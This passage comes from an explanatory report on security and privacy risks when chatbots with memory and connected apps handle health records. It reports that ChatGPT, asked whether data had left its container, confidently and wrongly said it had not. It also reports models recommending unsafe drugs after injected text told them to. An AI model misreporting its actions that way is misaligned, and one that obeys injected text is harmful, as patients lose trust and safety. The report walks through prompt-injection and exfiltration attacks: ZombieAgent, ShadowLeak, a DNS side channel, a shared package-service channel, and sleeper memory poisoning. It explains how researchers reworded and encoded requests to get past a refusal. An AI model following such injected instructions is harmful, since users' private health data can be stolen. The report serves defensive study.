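Babo reported the flaws on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a platform that handles such reports for companies. On 29 September he submitted a stronger version of the attack with a stated success rate of 100%, and Bugcrowd reproduced it the next day. The reproduction matters because Radware sells protection for AI agents and has an interest in alarming results. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, 81 days after the first report, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

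OpenAI made the fix the month before it released its first health version, so ZombieAgent never had access to hospital records synced through that product. Radware does not mention whether OpenAI removed rules that attackers might already have planted. Anyone who used connectors in late 2025 can read through their saved memories and delete any they don't recognize.

### Poisoned and "sleeper" memories

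*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) identifies four ways outside text can get into an agent's memory. The text can directly order the agent to save something, as in ZombieAgent. The agent may have a standing policy of saving whatever seems useful. It may summarize a long conversation to make room, and keep the summary. Or it may turn past experience into a procedure for later tasks. A product that ignores "save this" commands in documents blocks only the first. In the other three, the model selects what to keep, and hostile text can influence that selection.

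*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested a "sleeper" attack, in which a document causes the assistant to save a false memory about the user. The memory has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. The attacker can't see the user's saved memories or take part in that conversation. The researchers tested six models from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 700 pairs of a document and a false memory.

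They measured whether the assistant wrote the memory, whether a later chat retrieved it and whether the assistant then acted on it. The ranges below run from the most resistant model to the least resistant.

| Step | False preferences or beliefs | Memories meant to trigger an action |
|---|---|---|
| Written, when the model manages its own memory | 64.2–99.8% | 6.5–97.0% |
| Retrieved for a related question | 90–95% | 94–98% |
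| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 3–8% | 13–18% |
| Used, once retrieved for a related question | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| Whole attack, for a related question | 41.0–73.9% | 3.0–66.0% |

The third row shows why such a memory is hard to notice. Suppose a document plants the false memory that the user has no drug allergies. It would rarely come up in chats about recipes or holidays, but a question about antibiotics would very likely retrieve it. The model would treat it as helpful background, and the answer would look personalized.

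In the study, invented personal attributes were among the harder memories to plant, which is somewhat reassuring for this example. Commercial preferences were among the easiest. Results also varied widely by model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 storing 6.5% of the action memories and GPT-5.4 storing 97%. Part of the difference comes from the surrounding software, since GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers ran it in a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

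Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. This confirms that their laboratory setup was realistic, but 24 of 25 is not a success rate for attacks in general, because they chose the 25 from attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory.

A chatbot's memory of a real user is fuller than a test account's, which gives some protection against poisoning. *MemoryDojo* (2026) filled five memory systems with long, harmless conversation histories before attacking them. The poisoned items had less effect because they competed with ordinary memories for retrieval, but the attacks still worked. In three of the five systems, poisoning also made it harder for the agent to recall the harmless history. An attacker could therefore make an accurate record of someone's medication harder to recall, even without targeting that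 record.

People who review memories by eye can also miss attacks. *MemPoison* (2026) sorts attacks into three levels. At the simplest level, the attacker plants one false statement, which a careful reader might catch. At the second, the attacker spreads the falsehood over several entries that each look plausible. At the third, the memory seems neutral until a particular context triggers it.

Companies have already tried to plant memories in chatbots as a form of marketing. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes links that open a chatbot with a request already filled in, including an instruction to remember a company as a trusted source. Aviatrix, a security firm, summarizes Microsoft's count as more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries within 60 days, often behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Microsoft says the attempts varied in effectiveness, and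 the count doesn't measure how many users' memories changed. In health, a chatbot could keep recommending a clinic or supplement seller long after the user has forgotten clicking the link.

Rules that keep an agent's memories private do little to protect against false ones. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) proposes that an agent use a memory only if everyone in the current conversation was in the group present when the memory was recorded. In 79 synthetic scenarios, the rule let no forbidden fact through. But the owner always belongs to that group, so a planted falsehood about the owner's allergies still reaches the owner, whom it could harm.

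### Injected medical advice

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of harm directly in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, a JAMA Network Open study that simulated conversations between a patient and a chatbot in 12 clinical scenarios. They ran each scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, for a total of 108 attacked conversations, and ran 108 more without an attack for comparison.

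Each conversation had six turns, and the researchers added hidden text to the patient's message at the third. Some of this text steered the model towards recommending red ginseng or opioids in a way that fitted the patient's complaint. The text for more dangerous drugs cited invented studies and guidelines. An attack succeeded if the model gave the unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn.

The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did so every time. Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36 conversations, but refused all three times to suggest thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. At the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, the models still gave the unsafe advice in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations.

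The researchers then tried the thalidomide case on three larger models, five times each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four. Five runs per model is a very small test, and newer models have since replaced all three.

A more important limitation is that Lee and colleagues added the text to the patient's own message, as a malicious browser extension might. A model can reasonably follow instructions in its user's messages, so these rates probably overstate the danger from a sentence in a retrieved letter. The breakdown by severity also appears inconsistent. The paper reports success in 33 of 36 conversations at the highest level of harm, but it lists five scenarios at that level, which would make 45 conversations.

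In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) put the hostile text in the case record instead. They added a passage arguing for a wrong answer to each of 591 medical licensing exam questions, then counted how often a model that had been right without the passage switched to the attacker's choice. A single Qwen model switched in 28.7% of cases and a single Llama model in 52.2%. In one system where several copies of a model can discuss a case, the rates were 26.8% for Qwen and 60.9% for Llama. The discussion gave no consistent protection because every copy had read the same poisoned record.

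These are smaller open models, not the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, but the study also found a problem that better resistance to instructions may not solve, because the most troublesome passages contained none. One was a note that attributed the wrong answer to a team of specialists. In the study's example, it changed the advice for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive medication to reassurance. A filter that looks for commands misses such notes, which read like something a doctor would write. The best existing defence still let 31% of these attacks through with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

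When Sakib and colleagues showed the misled models the passage again and asked whether the patient's findings supported it, the models rejected it 84–89% of the time. They could recognize the bad advice but had not checked it while answering. A user can run a similar check by asking, in a separate step, which test results or symptoms support a recommendation. A reply that cites only an expert opinion in the file deserves suspicion.

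An attacker might also want the chatbot to leave something out. One experiment in *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) uses hidden text in clinical notes and medical images to try to make the model either omit a disease or add a drug recommendation. An omission is harder for a patient to catch because the reply contains no claim about the missing disease to check.

Attack success rates also don't translate directly into injuries. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of medical prompt injection, explains that a common measure counts how often a model obeys injected instructions. Obeying an instruction about formatting harms nobody, while a dangerous recommendation can sound professional and include all the usual disclaimers.

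### Who can write in a medical record

Some parts of a medical record give outsiders more room to hide an instruction than others. A cholesterol value is a number with a unit, which leaves almost no room. Free text leaves plenty, and much of it comes from outside the hospital, in referral letters, records from other clinics, insurance correspondence, intake forms and patient portal messages. Patients write some of this text themselves, but in a personal chatbot that matters little unless someone else has their login, because patients have no reason to attack themselves.

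Text can also move within the record. Sakib and colleagues note that progress notes include material copied from earlier notes and other systems. If a clinician pastes a paragraph from an outside letter into a visit summary, the chatbot receives it as part of the hospital's own note. A label on the original letter, such as "external document", might not be copied with it.

Instructions can also be hidden in images. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists images, their metadata and invisible characters among the ways to disguise them. Scans usually come from the hospital's own equipment, but a photograph of a rash or a disc from another clinic comes from outside.

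An intruder who breaks into a hospital's systems could write text anywhere in them. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) observes that ordinary data tampering can now lead to prompt injection, since models read the altered data as part of their prompts. The intruder could already read the records, so the new danger for patients is mainly that the chatbot gives them inaccurate advice or that the attack reaches their other connected accounts.

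A chatbot that hospital staff use across many charts carries a different risk, that one patient's document could expose other patients' data. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* warns that a poorly secured model with access to confidential patient data could lead to serious privacy breaches, for instance by answering a request for everyone with a particular diagnosis.

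None of the studies and disclosures above documents an attack through a real patient's record, and no such case appears to be public. Lee and colleagues used simulated conversations, Sakib and colleagues used exam questions and did not study how the text would get into a record, and Radware altered ChatGPT's memory rather than a hospital's files. The lack of cases is only weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack would look like a normal reply, and a patient harmed by bad advice might never suspect that a letter had caused it. An attacker may not need the hospital chart, since a patient might upload a PDF labelled "test results" that contains the same text.

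## Closing the ways data can leave

Suppose a chatbot follows instructions hidden in a letter, looks up the patient's cholesterol results and tries to send them to the attacker's server. If the software around the model blocks that request, the results don't reach the attacker, even though the model followed the instructions.

OpenAI compares the model to a customer service worker who can hand out refunds. Some callers will lie convincingly, so the company caps refunds in its software instead of relying on the worker to spot every lie. OpenAI says filters that scan incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Blocking the ways data can leave prevents theft even if nobody notices the attack, but it doesn't stop an attack from making the chatbot give bad advice.

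### Web addresses that carry data

When a browser or chatbot opens a web page, the site receives the full address and usually logs it. If the address ends in "LDL-160", whoever runs the site can read the lab result in the log, even if the page is blank.

Letting the chatbot open only well-known sites isn't enough to stop data leaking, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons. Many respectable sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a request can pass the check and still reach the attacker. A strict list would also produce so many false alarms that users would learn to click through them. AgentFlayer also showed that an attacker can rent space on a trusted site.

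OpenAI's safeguard, Safe Url, checks the exact address, not just the site. A crawler with no access to anyone's chats or accounts builds an index of addresses it finds on the public web. ChatGPT automatically opens addresses in this index, because an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's lab results. If an address isn't in the index, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

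This defence also prevents ChatGPT from freely opening private links. A clinic's booking link with a code for one patient is not on the public web, so it should trigger the warning. The user can probably get around this by pasting the link into the chat. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger writes that, as far as he understands, ChatGPT treats an address in the user's own message as safe for that chat.

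An attacker who owns several pages in the index can still extract small amounts of data by giving each page a meaning and seeing which one ChatGPT opens. Radware's ZombieAgent got past an earlier address restriction in a similar way. Choosing one page out of *n* reveals log₂ *n* bits of information. Two pages are enough to answer yes or no, and 1,024 pages could identify one diagnosis from a list of 1,024. Stealing a whole mailbox this way would be slow, but a health secret can be as short as whether someone is pregnant.

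Rehberger suggests that ChatGPT could briefly keep a copy of each page or refuse to open the same address twice in one session. Either would make it harder to spell out a long message, but an attacker could still get a single yes-or-no answer.

Web searches also send data out. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* said in late November 2026 that ChatGPT can use information from connected apps when it writes web search queries. A question about drug interactions could therefore put the name of a user's medication into a search, even with no attacker involved.

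### Images and link previews

EchoLeak and AgentFlayer both sent data out through image addresses, which a chat app loads without a click. Rehberger had reported this route to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. In May of that year Microsoft generally stopped Bing Chat, its chatbot at the time, from loading images, but two years later EchoLeak used an image route in another Microsoft product.

OpenAI added its first check on web addresses in December 2023. Rehberger found ways around it, and found that the Mac and iPhone apps didn't have it. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025. Rehberger still worries that some of the company's developers may not know about it and will leave it out of new features. Anyone assessing a connection should therefore look at the phone and desktop apps separately from the website.

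The surest way to stop this leak is to display no external images, but the user then loses useful ones, such as a photo for identifying a pill.

Data can also leave through link previews in messaging apps. When someone posts a link in Slack or Telegram, the app may fetch the page to show a preview, which sends the same request as a click. PromptArmor, a security firm, warns that an assistant used through such an app can leak data as soon as it replies. The firm found that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, was exposed by default when used through Telegram. In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, Willison (2024) shares a simple fix from Rehberger for Slack. An app's developer can turn off previews for the messages the app posts, so readers see a plain link without a title or picture.

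### ShadowLeak and requests from OpenAI's servers

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends 5 to 30 minutes reading web pages, files and connected accounts before it writes a report. It browses from OpenAI's servers, so its web requests don't come from the user's device. In Radware's *ShadowLeak*, Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly used Deep Research to take personal data from a Gmail account.

The researchers sent the victim an email that looked like office administration and contained instructions for ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The inbox also held a genuine message from human resources with an employee's name and address. When the victim asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails about a new employee, the agent read both messages. It then put the employee's details into a web address on the researchers' server and opened it. ChatGPT did not ask for confirmation or show anything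 on the screen.

At first, the agent refused a plain request to send personal data to an outside address, even when the email presented the transfer as something the user wanted. Later versions got it to open the address, but sometimes without the data. The researchers finally got the model to encode the details first, supposedly for security, so the software that carried out the request received only a harmless-looking string. A filter that searches outgoing requests for names or lab values would miss this. Safe Url doesn't have to recognize the data, since an address ending in a newly made string won't be in the index.

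Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but doesn't say how many it ran. OpenAI reproduces what appears to be the same email and reports that it worked 50% of the time. Both figures could be right, because Radware used several versions of the email and sent OpenAI a more reliable one the day after its first report. Even 50% is far too high for an assistant that reads a mailbox every day.

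Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it resolved on 3 September. In between, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned publicly that a malicious email could make a model leak data. heise's *ShadowLeak* criticized Altman for not mentioning that the company already knew of a working example.

At the time, OpenAI restricted which image addresses ChatGPT could display, but Radware saw no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open, so data could still leak through those. As with ZombieAgent, security software on the user's side can't detect such a leak. Radware recommends stripping hidden text from emails, though it considers this only partly effective. It also recommends monitoring whether an agent's actions match the user's goal, a service it sells.

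By March 2026, OpenAI was applying Safe Url to Deep Research's searches and page visits. The agent therefore can't freely follow every link it finds, and a report may miss pages that aren't in the index. Turning off Deep Research does more to prevent data from leaving this way, but the user then has to compare the sources by hand.

### Code that runs inside the chatbot

ChatGPT can chart five years of cholesterol results by writing a short program and running it in a container, an isolated computing environment on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI designed the container to prevent programs inside it from contacting the internet directly. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that data could still leave through a channel OpenAI had not blocked.

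Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. The lookup can travel through several servers to the one responsible for that name. An attacker who runs that server can see every name looked up there, including any data placed in the name. OpenAI had blocked ordinary connections from the container but left these lookups working.

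Check Point Research demonstrated the problem with a "personal doctor" built as a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions and share. The user described some symptoms and asked it to interpret an uploaded PDF of lab results that included the patient's name. The GPT gave a normal-looking assessment while the container sent both the name and this assessment to the researchers' server.

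The attacker didn't need the whole PDF. A short assessment is easier to send through a narrow channel, and it may reveal more than a page of numbers because it includes the model's interpretation of them.

When the user then asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT confidently answered that it had not and that the file was only in a secure internal location. According to Check Point Research, the model treated the container as unable to send data out, so it did not identify the transfer. ChatGPT also did not show the approval request that normally appears when a custom GPT sends data to an outside service. Asking a chatbot whether it has leaked data is therefore not a reliable check.

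The channel worked in both directions, so an attacker could also send commands to the container. These commands bypassed the model and its safety checks, and the results never appeared in the chat.

OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026 and told Check Point Research that it had already found the underlying problem itself. The researchers don't describe the fix. The usual remedy is to block lookups of outside names or allow only approved ones. Users lose almost nothing, because the container was never supposed to reach the internet.

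However, programs sometimes need extra software, which OpenAI supplied through an internal package service. That service became the next way for data to leave. In *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, published on 8 September 2026, Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research described a channel between the containers of different ChatGPT accounts.

OpenAI had prevented the containers from contacting each other, but they could all reach the package service. A container could attach text to an item there, and a stranger's container could read it moments later, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. The researchers split larger amounts of data into pieces and reassembled them in the receiving container.

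The victim first had to paste in a malicious prompt, or open a shared conversation or use a custom GPT that contained one, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026). After that, a single ordinary message from the victim triggered the attack. ChatGPT answered the message, but also collected a hidden command from the package service, carried it out and left the result there for the attacker. In the demonstration, it took email data from the victim's connected Gmail account.

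The attacker didn't need a stolen password or a server to receive the data. Safe Url would have had nothing to check, because the data never went to an outside address. OpenAI has since shut down the service involved, and the channel had stopped working by the time Check Point Research finished its report. A provider can prevent a repeat by giving containers read-only access to packages or by keeping a separate store for each account. Users should notice little difference, though separate stores cost the provider more to run.

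Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* reported that, until May 2024, OpenAI ran the custom GPTs a person used in one shared container, so one GPT could read or overwrite files the person had given to another. A badly made recipe GPT could have read a lab report uploaded to a different GPT.

### Write actions in other connected apps

A chatbot connected to email, calendar or file-sharing apps can leak lab results without a hidden channel. It can put them in a message, an invitation or a shared file, and the connected app will deliver them. Address checks and sealed containers don't prevent this. To prevent it, the user has to disconnect the app or block its write actions, and then copy each draft and send it by hand.

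Permission settings limit how data can leave. Under "Allow read actions", ChatGPT asks before it changes anything, but the default setting allows low-risk actions without asking. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email and sharing health information among the actions that may need additional review, so ChatGPT may not ask before every email.

Before ChatGPT takes an action in another plugin that could disclose health information, OpenAI uses additional safeguards that "help check that the sharing matches your request". If the user asks ChatGPT to send a running partner a training plan, these safeguards should let it send the plan but stop it from sharing a diagnosis or sending the plan to an unfamiliar recipient.

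OpenAI has described this check in almost the same words since July 2026 and tests it with staged attacks, but it hasn't published the results or explained how the check works. If a model judges the request, the letter that misled the chatbot could mislead that model too. Ordinary code that compared the recipient with the user's own message would be harder to fool. The check applies only to actions in other plugins, and OpenAI doesn't describe it as covering web requests or code.

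Even when a chatbot only reads from an app, it can send data to the app's maker. OpenAI says an app may receive relevant context from the conversation and, if memory is on, from the user's memories. If a user asks a recipe app for dinner ideas, the app could receive information about an allergy, and its maker's privacy policy would then apply to that information.

Some users can also set ChatGPT to run a task whenever a new Gmail message arrives. An attacker then doesn't have to wait for the user to ask about email, because the hostile message starts the task. The task pauses if an action needs approval. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the version for medical organizations, OpenAI turns such tasks off by default and tells customers not to use them for patient data.

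### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that closes several of these ways for data to leave. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for organizations, including those using ChatGPT for Healthcare. On 4 June, OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts, where users can turn it on under Settings, then Security. The table gives the rules for personal accounts, as OpenAI described them in early December 2026.

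| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only | Some results are missing or out of date |
| Images | May not appear in regular replies; no fetching from the web | No web photos or diagrams; uploading and generating images still work |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off | No long research reports or tasks carried out on websites |
| Code made in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | No network access | Small programs can't use live data |
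| File downloads | Off | The user has to upload files for analysis |
| Connected apps | No live access or write actions that conflict with the protections | No Finances feature or shopping agents; other apps may lose functions |
| Memory, file uploads, shared conversations, model training | Unchanged | The user's existing settings still apply |

The wording on apps has changed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reports that in June, connectors that used synced data kept working, while the mode blocked live access and all write actions. Synced data is less risky because OpenAI already has a copy, so ChatGPT can search it without contacting an outside service. The December rules for personal accounts don't mention synced data, and they block live access and write actions only when these conflict with the mode's protections.

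Connected health records probably stay readable in Lockdown Mode, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. ChatGPT syncs the records to OpenAI's systems, which fits the June rule, and OpenAI lists Finances, but not Health, as unavailable there. However, Health launched seven weeks after the June rollout, and OpenAI's help article on Health doesn't mention Lockdown Mode.

Users can check whether their records are available in the mode by turning it on, starting a new chat and using "@Health" to ask for an old lab result they have never discussed with ChatGPT. A result they have discussed could come from memory or a past chat. If the records are unavailable, users can still upload a PDF from the patient portal.

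Because memory stays on in Lockdown Mode, a false memory planted while the mode is on could take effect later in a chat where it is off and data can leave. OpenAI lets users turn the mode off for a single chat, which makes this more likely. For people who do so regularly, setting Health to "Always ask" adds protection, because ChatGPT then has to ask before it reads the records in that chat. Lockdown Mode also doesn't limit network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and its list of restricted features doesn't mention dots, the always-on agents that can now use health records.

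In a managed workspace, the administrator decides which apps work. The mode doesn't switch them all off, so if a hospital turns it on but still lets the chatbot post to a widely visible messaging app, data can leave through that app.

### Guarantees and test results

OpenAI calls Lockdown Mode "deterministic", meaning the software disables a feature every time, without using a model to judge whether a request looks suspicious. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed this because a clever attack can subvert that kind of model too.

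Turning off live browsing makes every attempt to use it fail, whereas a test can only estimate how often attacks succeed. In the Anthropic test mentioned earlier, none of 720 attacks succeeded. Even if those attacks were independent and typical of future ones, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/720, or 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers also look for methods that the test didn't include.

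A guarantee of this kind covers only the ways out the designers thought of. OpenAI had also designed its code container to have no direct internet access, but the patient's name still got out through DNS. Lockdown Mode launched a week before OpenAI finished fixing that flaw, and its list of disabled features didn't include code execution. Check Point Research doesn't say whether its attack worked in Lockdown Mode.

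Safe Url's protection is only partly guaranteed. It follows a fixed rule when it looks up an address in the index, but it relies on the assumption that a public address reveals nothing private, which is usually but not always true.

No independent test of Lockdown Mode appears to be public as of early December 2026. Going by OpenAI's description, Willison judged the mode favourably, but he also concluded that if it is needed, ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from taking data.

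OpenAI said in February that most users don't need the mode. In June its security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended it for people at higher risk, including those at risk because of the kind of data they work with. People who connect medical records alongside a mailbox seem to fit that description. Someone who mainly wants to understand old results and prepare questions for a doctor would lose little by leaving the mode on, since a stored page about cholesterol is usually good enough. To check a drug recall announced that morning, they would need to open the regulator's website themselves.

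## Keeping health facts out of unrelated conversations

Lockdown Mode doesn't help if users send the data out themselves. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the side effects of a higher dose of blood-pressure medicine. A month later, they ask it for a letter asking their employer for Friday mornings off, and the draft gives the new dose as the reason. If they send the letter after a quick glance, the employer learns about the dose without any attack.

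The user may not know that the chatbot saved the dose. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories on its own. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar share, 95% of 7,051 memory updates. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) notes that 35% of the 80 users in the first study had health information in memory.

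### What is wrong with the letter

The dose isn't strictly a secret, since the doctor, the pharmacist and probably the insurer all know it. Contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), explains why the letter is a problem anyway. On this view, people keep their privacy when information flows by the norms of the setting in which they shared it. Five things describe a flow:

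| | Question about side effects | Letter to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user | The user, with the chatbot's draft |
| Recipient | The chatbot and the company that runs it | The employer |
| Subject | The user | The user |
| Type of information | A medicine and its dose | A medicine and its dose |
| Condition of sharing | Use it to answer a medical question | None for the dose; the user only wanted time off |

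The information and its subject are the same in both columns, but the employer is a new recipient and the user never agreed to the new purpose. If the letter went to an occupational health nurse deciding whether the user could safely drive a forklift, the dose might belong in it. The chatbot has to judge whether each fact is appropriate for each recipient, so a fixed list of forbidden topics won't work.

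Even when someone first asks a chatbot a health question, the information goes to both the chatbot and the company that stores the data. Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell chatbots. Six found it easier to tell a chatbot about their disability than to tell people, and they mostly thought of the chatbot as a helper that doesn't judge. Three others thought mainly of the company storing the data, and they shared less.

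### Facts stated outright

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell which facts belong in a message. They invented 10 people with an average of 147 facts each, on topics such as health, money, work and legal trouble, and put all of one person's facts in the model's context. The model then wrote messages for about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease.

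The researchers had GPT-5 decide which facts belonged in each message while playing three kinds of people, from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned. They kept only the decisions on which all three agreed. A second model then checked the messages for leaks, which counted only if the message explicitly stated the whole fact.

Some of the leaks resembled the example above. One message to a university's financial aid office included an increase in blood-pressure medication, with the date. Another, to a bank's loan officer, included the applicant's drop in weight from 102 to 85 kilograms.

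Leak rates ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B, with GPT-5 at 25.1%. Each rate is the share of a person's facts that leaked at least once across all the tasks, not the share of messages that contained a leak. With five drafts per task, or about 230 per person, repetition raises the rate quickly. If a fact has a probability *p* of leaking in one draft, it leaks at least once in *n* drafts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a 5% chance becomes about 23% over five drafts.

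With one draft per task, GPT-5 had leaked 9.6% of the facts after 40 tasks, or roughly 14 facts per person. This is a better guide to ordinary use than 25.1% because most people send only one draft of a letter, but it is still a lot of private facts to send to the wrong people.

GPT-4o leaked the least, but it included only 44% of the facts the messages needed, compared with 58% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-5 often identified the right topic but not which details to share. It gave the financial aid office 82% of the financial facts the office needed, along with 14% of the financial facts it should have withheld. Adding more unneeded facts to memory increased leaks without making the messages more complete.

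Training a model to be helpful may make it more likely to bring personal facts into unrelated conversations. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned for helpfulness can mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *BenchPreS* found that models that follow stored preferences more closely also apply them more often in messages where they don't belong.

### Facts the recipient can guess

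Newer models rarely name a condition if their instructions tell them not to overshare, but they can still give it away. In an example from *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot booking a work trip for someone with diabetes asks the travel coordinator for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The chatbot never mentions diabetes, but the coordinator can probably guess.

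Huang and colleagues tested five models on 950 cases, which combined 10 invented people, 10 sensitive traits and 10 routine requests about travel, meals or scheduling. The traits included pregnancy, high blood pressure, religion and low income. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read only the reply and made up to three guesses about the person's private traits. The researchers scored only cases where the request didn't require the sensitive information, and subtracted the rate of correct guesses for the same people when that information was not in memory.

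A trait counted as leaked if any of five replies revealed it. The privacy instruction was for the model to include only the personal details the recipient needed.

| Model | Named | Guessed | Named, with privacy instruction | Guessed, with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
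| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Checking letters for disease names would therefore miss most of these leaks. Giving GPT-6.1-Sol more time to reason didn't solve the problem. Removing the name of the condition from its memory didn't either, because the remaining details, such as insulin and a glucose monitor, were enough to shape the reply. Hospital records contain many such details.

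The guessing model had instructions to look for private traits, so it was probably more persistent than a hotel clerk would be. Some of the "leaks" were also requests a user might want made. Huang and colleagues suggest asking whether the room has a refrigerator, without mentioning medicine. This meets the same need and reveals much less.

### Traces in ordinary text

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) defined a leak even more broadly. They asked whether someone could tell that a memory had been in the model's context, even if the message neither stated it nor hinted at it. A message's wording, length and formatting can all change slightly depending on what is in the context.

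Researchers took 15 facts about one of the invented people in CIMemories and varied which of them Claude Opus 4.6 had in its context while it wrote routine messages. They then trained a small model to judge from each message whether a given fact had been in the context. It detected 64% of the facts that were present, but wrongly reported about 32% of those that were absent. The difference between these rates, 0.319, is its advantage over random guessing. A model that only looked for facts stated in the message had an advantage of 0.058.

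An employer couldn't conclude much from a test with so many false alarms. At a stricter setting, with false alarms at 2.4%, the trained model caught only 14% of the facts, compared with 8% for the one that looked for stated facts. Someone using the method would also need to know which facts to look for and collect many outputs from the same chatbot model for training. The result is evidence that irrelevant memories influence ordinary text, but the method is unlikely to harm the person asking for Friday mornings off.

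In another experiment, the researchers told models to protect a secret number and then gave them harmless tasks, such as listing random numbers. The models tended to avoid the secret number, and a trained decoder could recover it from the gap. With Claude Opus 4.6, a long and emphatic confidentiality policy made the digits much easier to recover than a short instruction did. Nobody has shown this for a diagnosis, but leaving a health fact out of the context is safer than repeatedly telling the model never to reveal it.

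### Facts pieced together from several chats

A chatbot can reveal a health fact by combining memories that aren't sensitive on their own. For example, a user might ask it to note an appointment on a certain date, then mention the booking code in another chat. In a third chat, the user pastes in a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. When the user later asks for a packing list, the chatbot could connect the three and mention the counselling.

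*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a test built from 288 invented cases of this kind. Six memory systems processed the conversations, and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the retrieved memories to complete an ordinary task that didn't require the secret. A case counted as a leak only if at least two of three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date.

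The model disclosed the full secret in 5.9–13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, despite instructions not to volunteer private facts. With the complete conversations in its context, it disclosed the secret in 22.9% of cases. The memory systems leaked less partly because they sometimes failed to save or retrieve one of the pieces, and such failures are not a reliable protection.

Disclosure also depended on the links between records. In 207 cases, the researchers removed the shared names and codes connecting the records but left the service, place and date visible. This reduced disclosure from 25.6% to 8.7% when the model had the whole history as separate items. MemJoin covers only conversations, but a chatbot with connectors could find the date in a calendar, the code in an email and the clinic in a medical record.

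### How much invented people can tell us

All four experiments used invented people, so their percentages don't measure how often real users' health facts leak. Every MemJoin case contains a secret to discover, while many real histories may have none. In CIMemories, models labelled which facts were private, and the three personas may not match any particular user's wishes. The study of traces covered a single profile.

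The invented people in CIMemories also have unusually full memories. Dash's 80 users averaged about 26 memories each, compared with 147 facts in CIMemories. Leaks in CIMemories rose as unneeded facts accumulated, so its rates are probably too high for a chatbot that has only saved memories. But a person who connects years of hospital records may give the chatbot far more than 147 facts.

Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable than the leak rates it reports. If the same invented person and the same task produce fewer leaks under one setup than another, the difference in setup is probably the cause.

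### What people want a chatbot to remember

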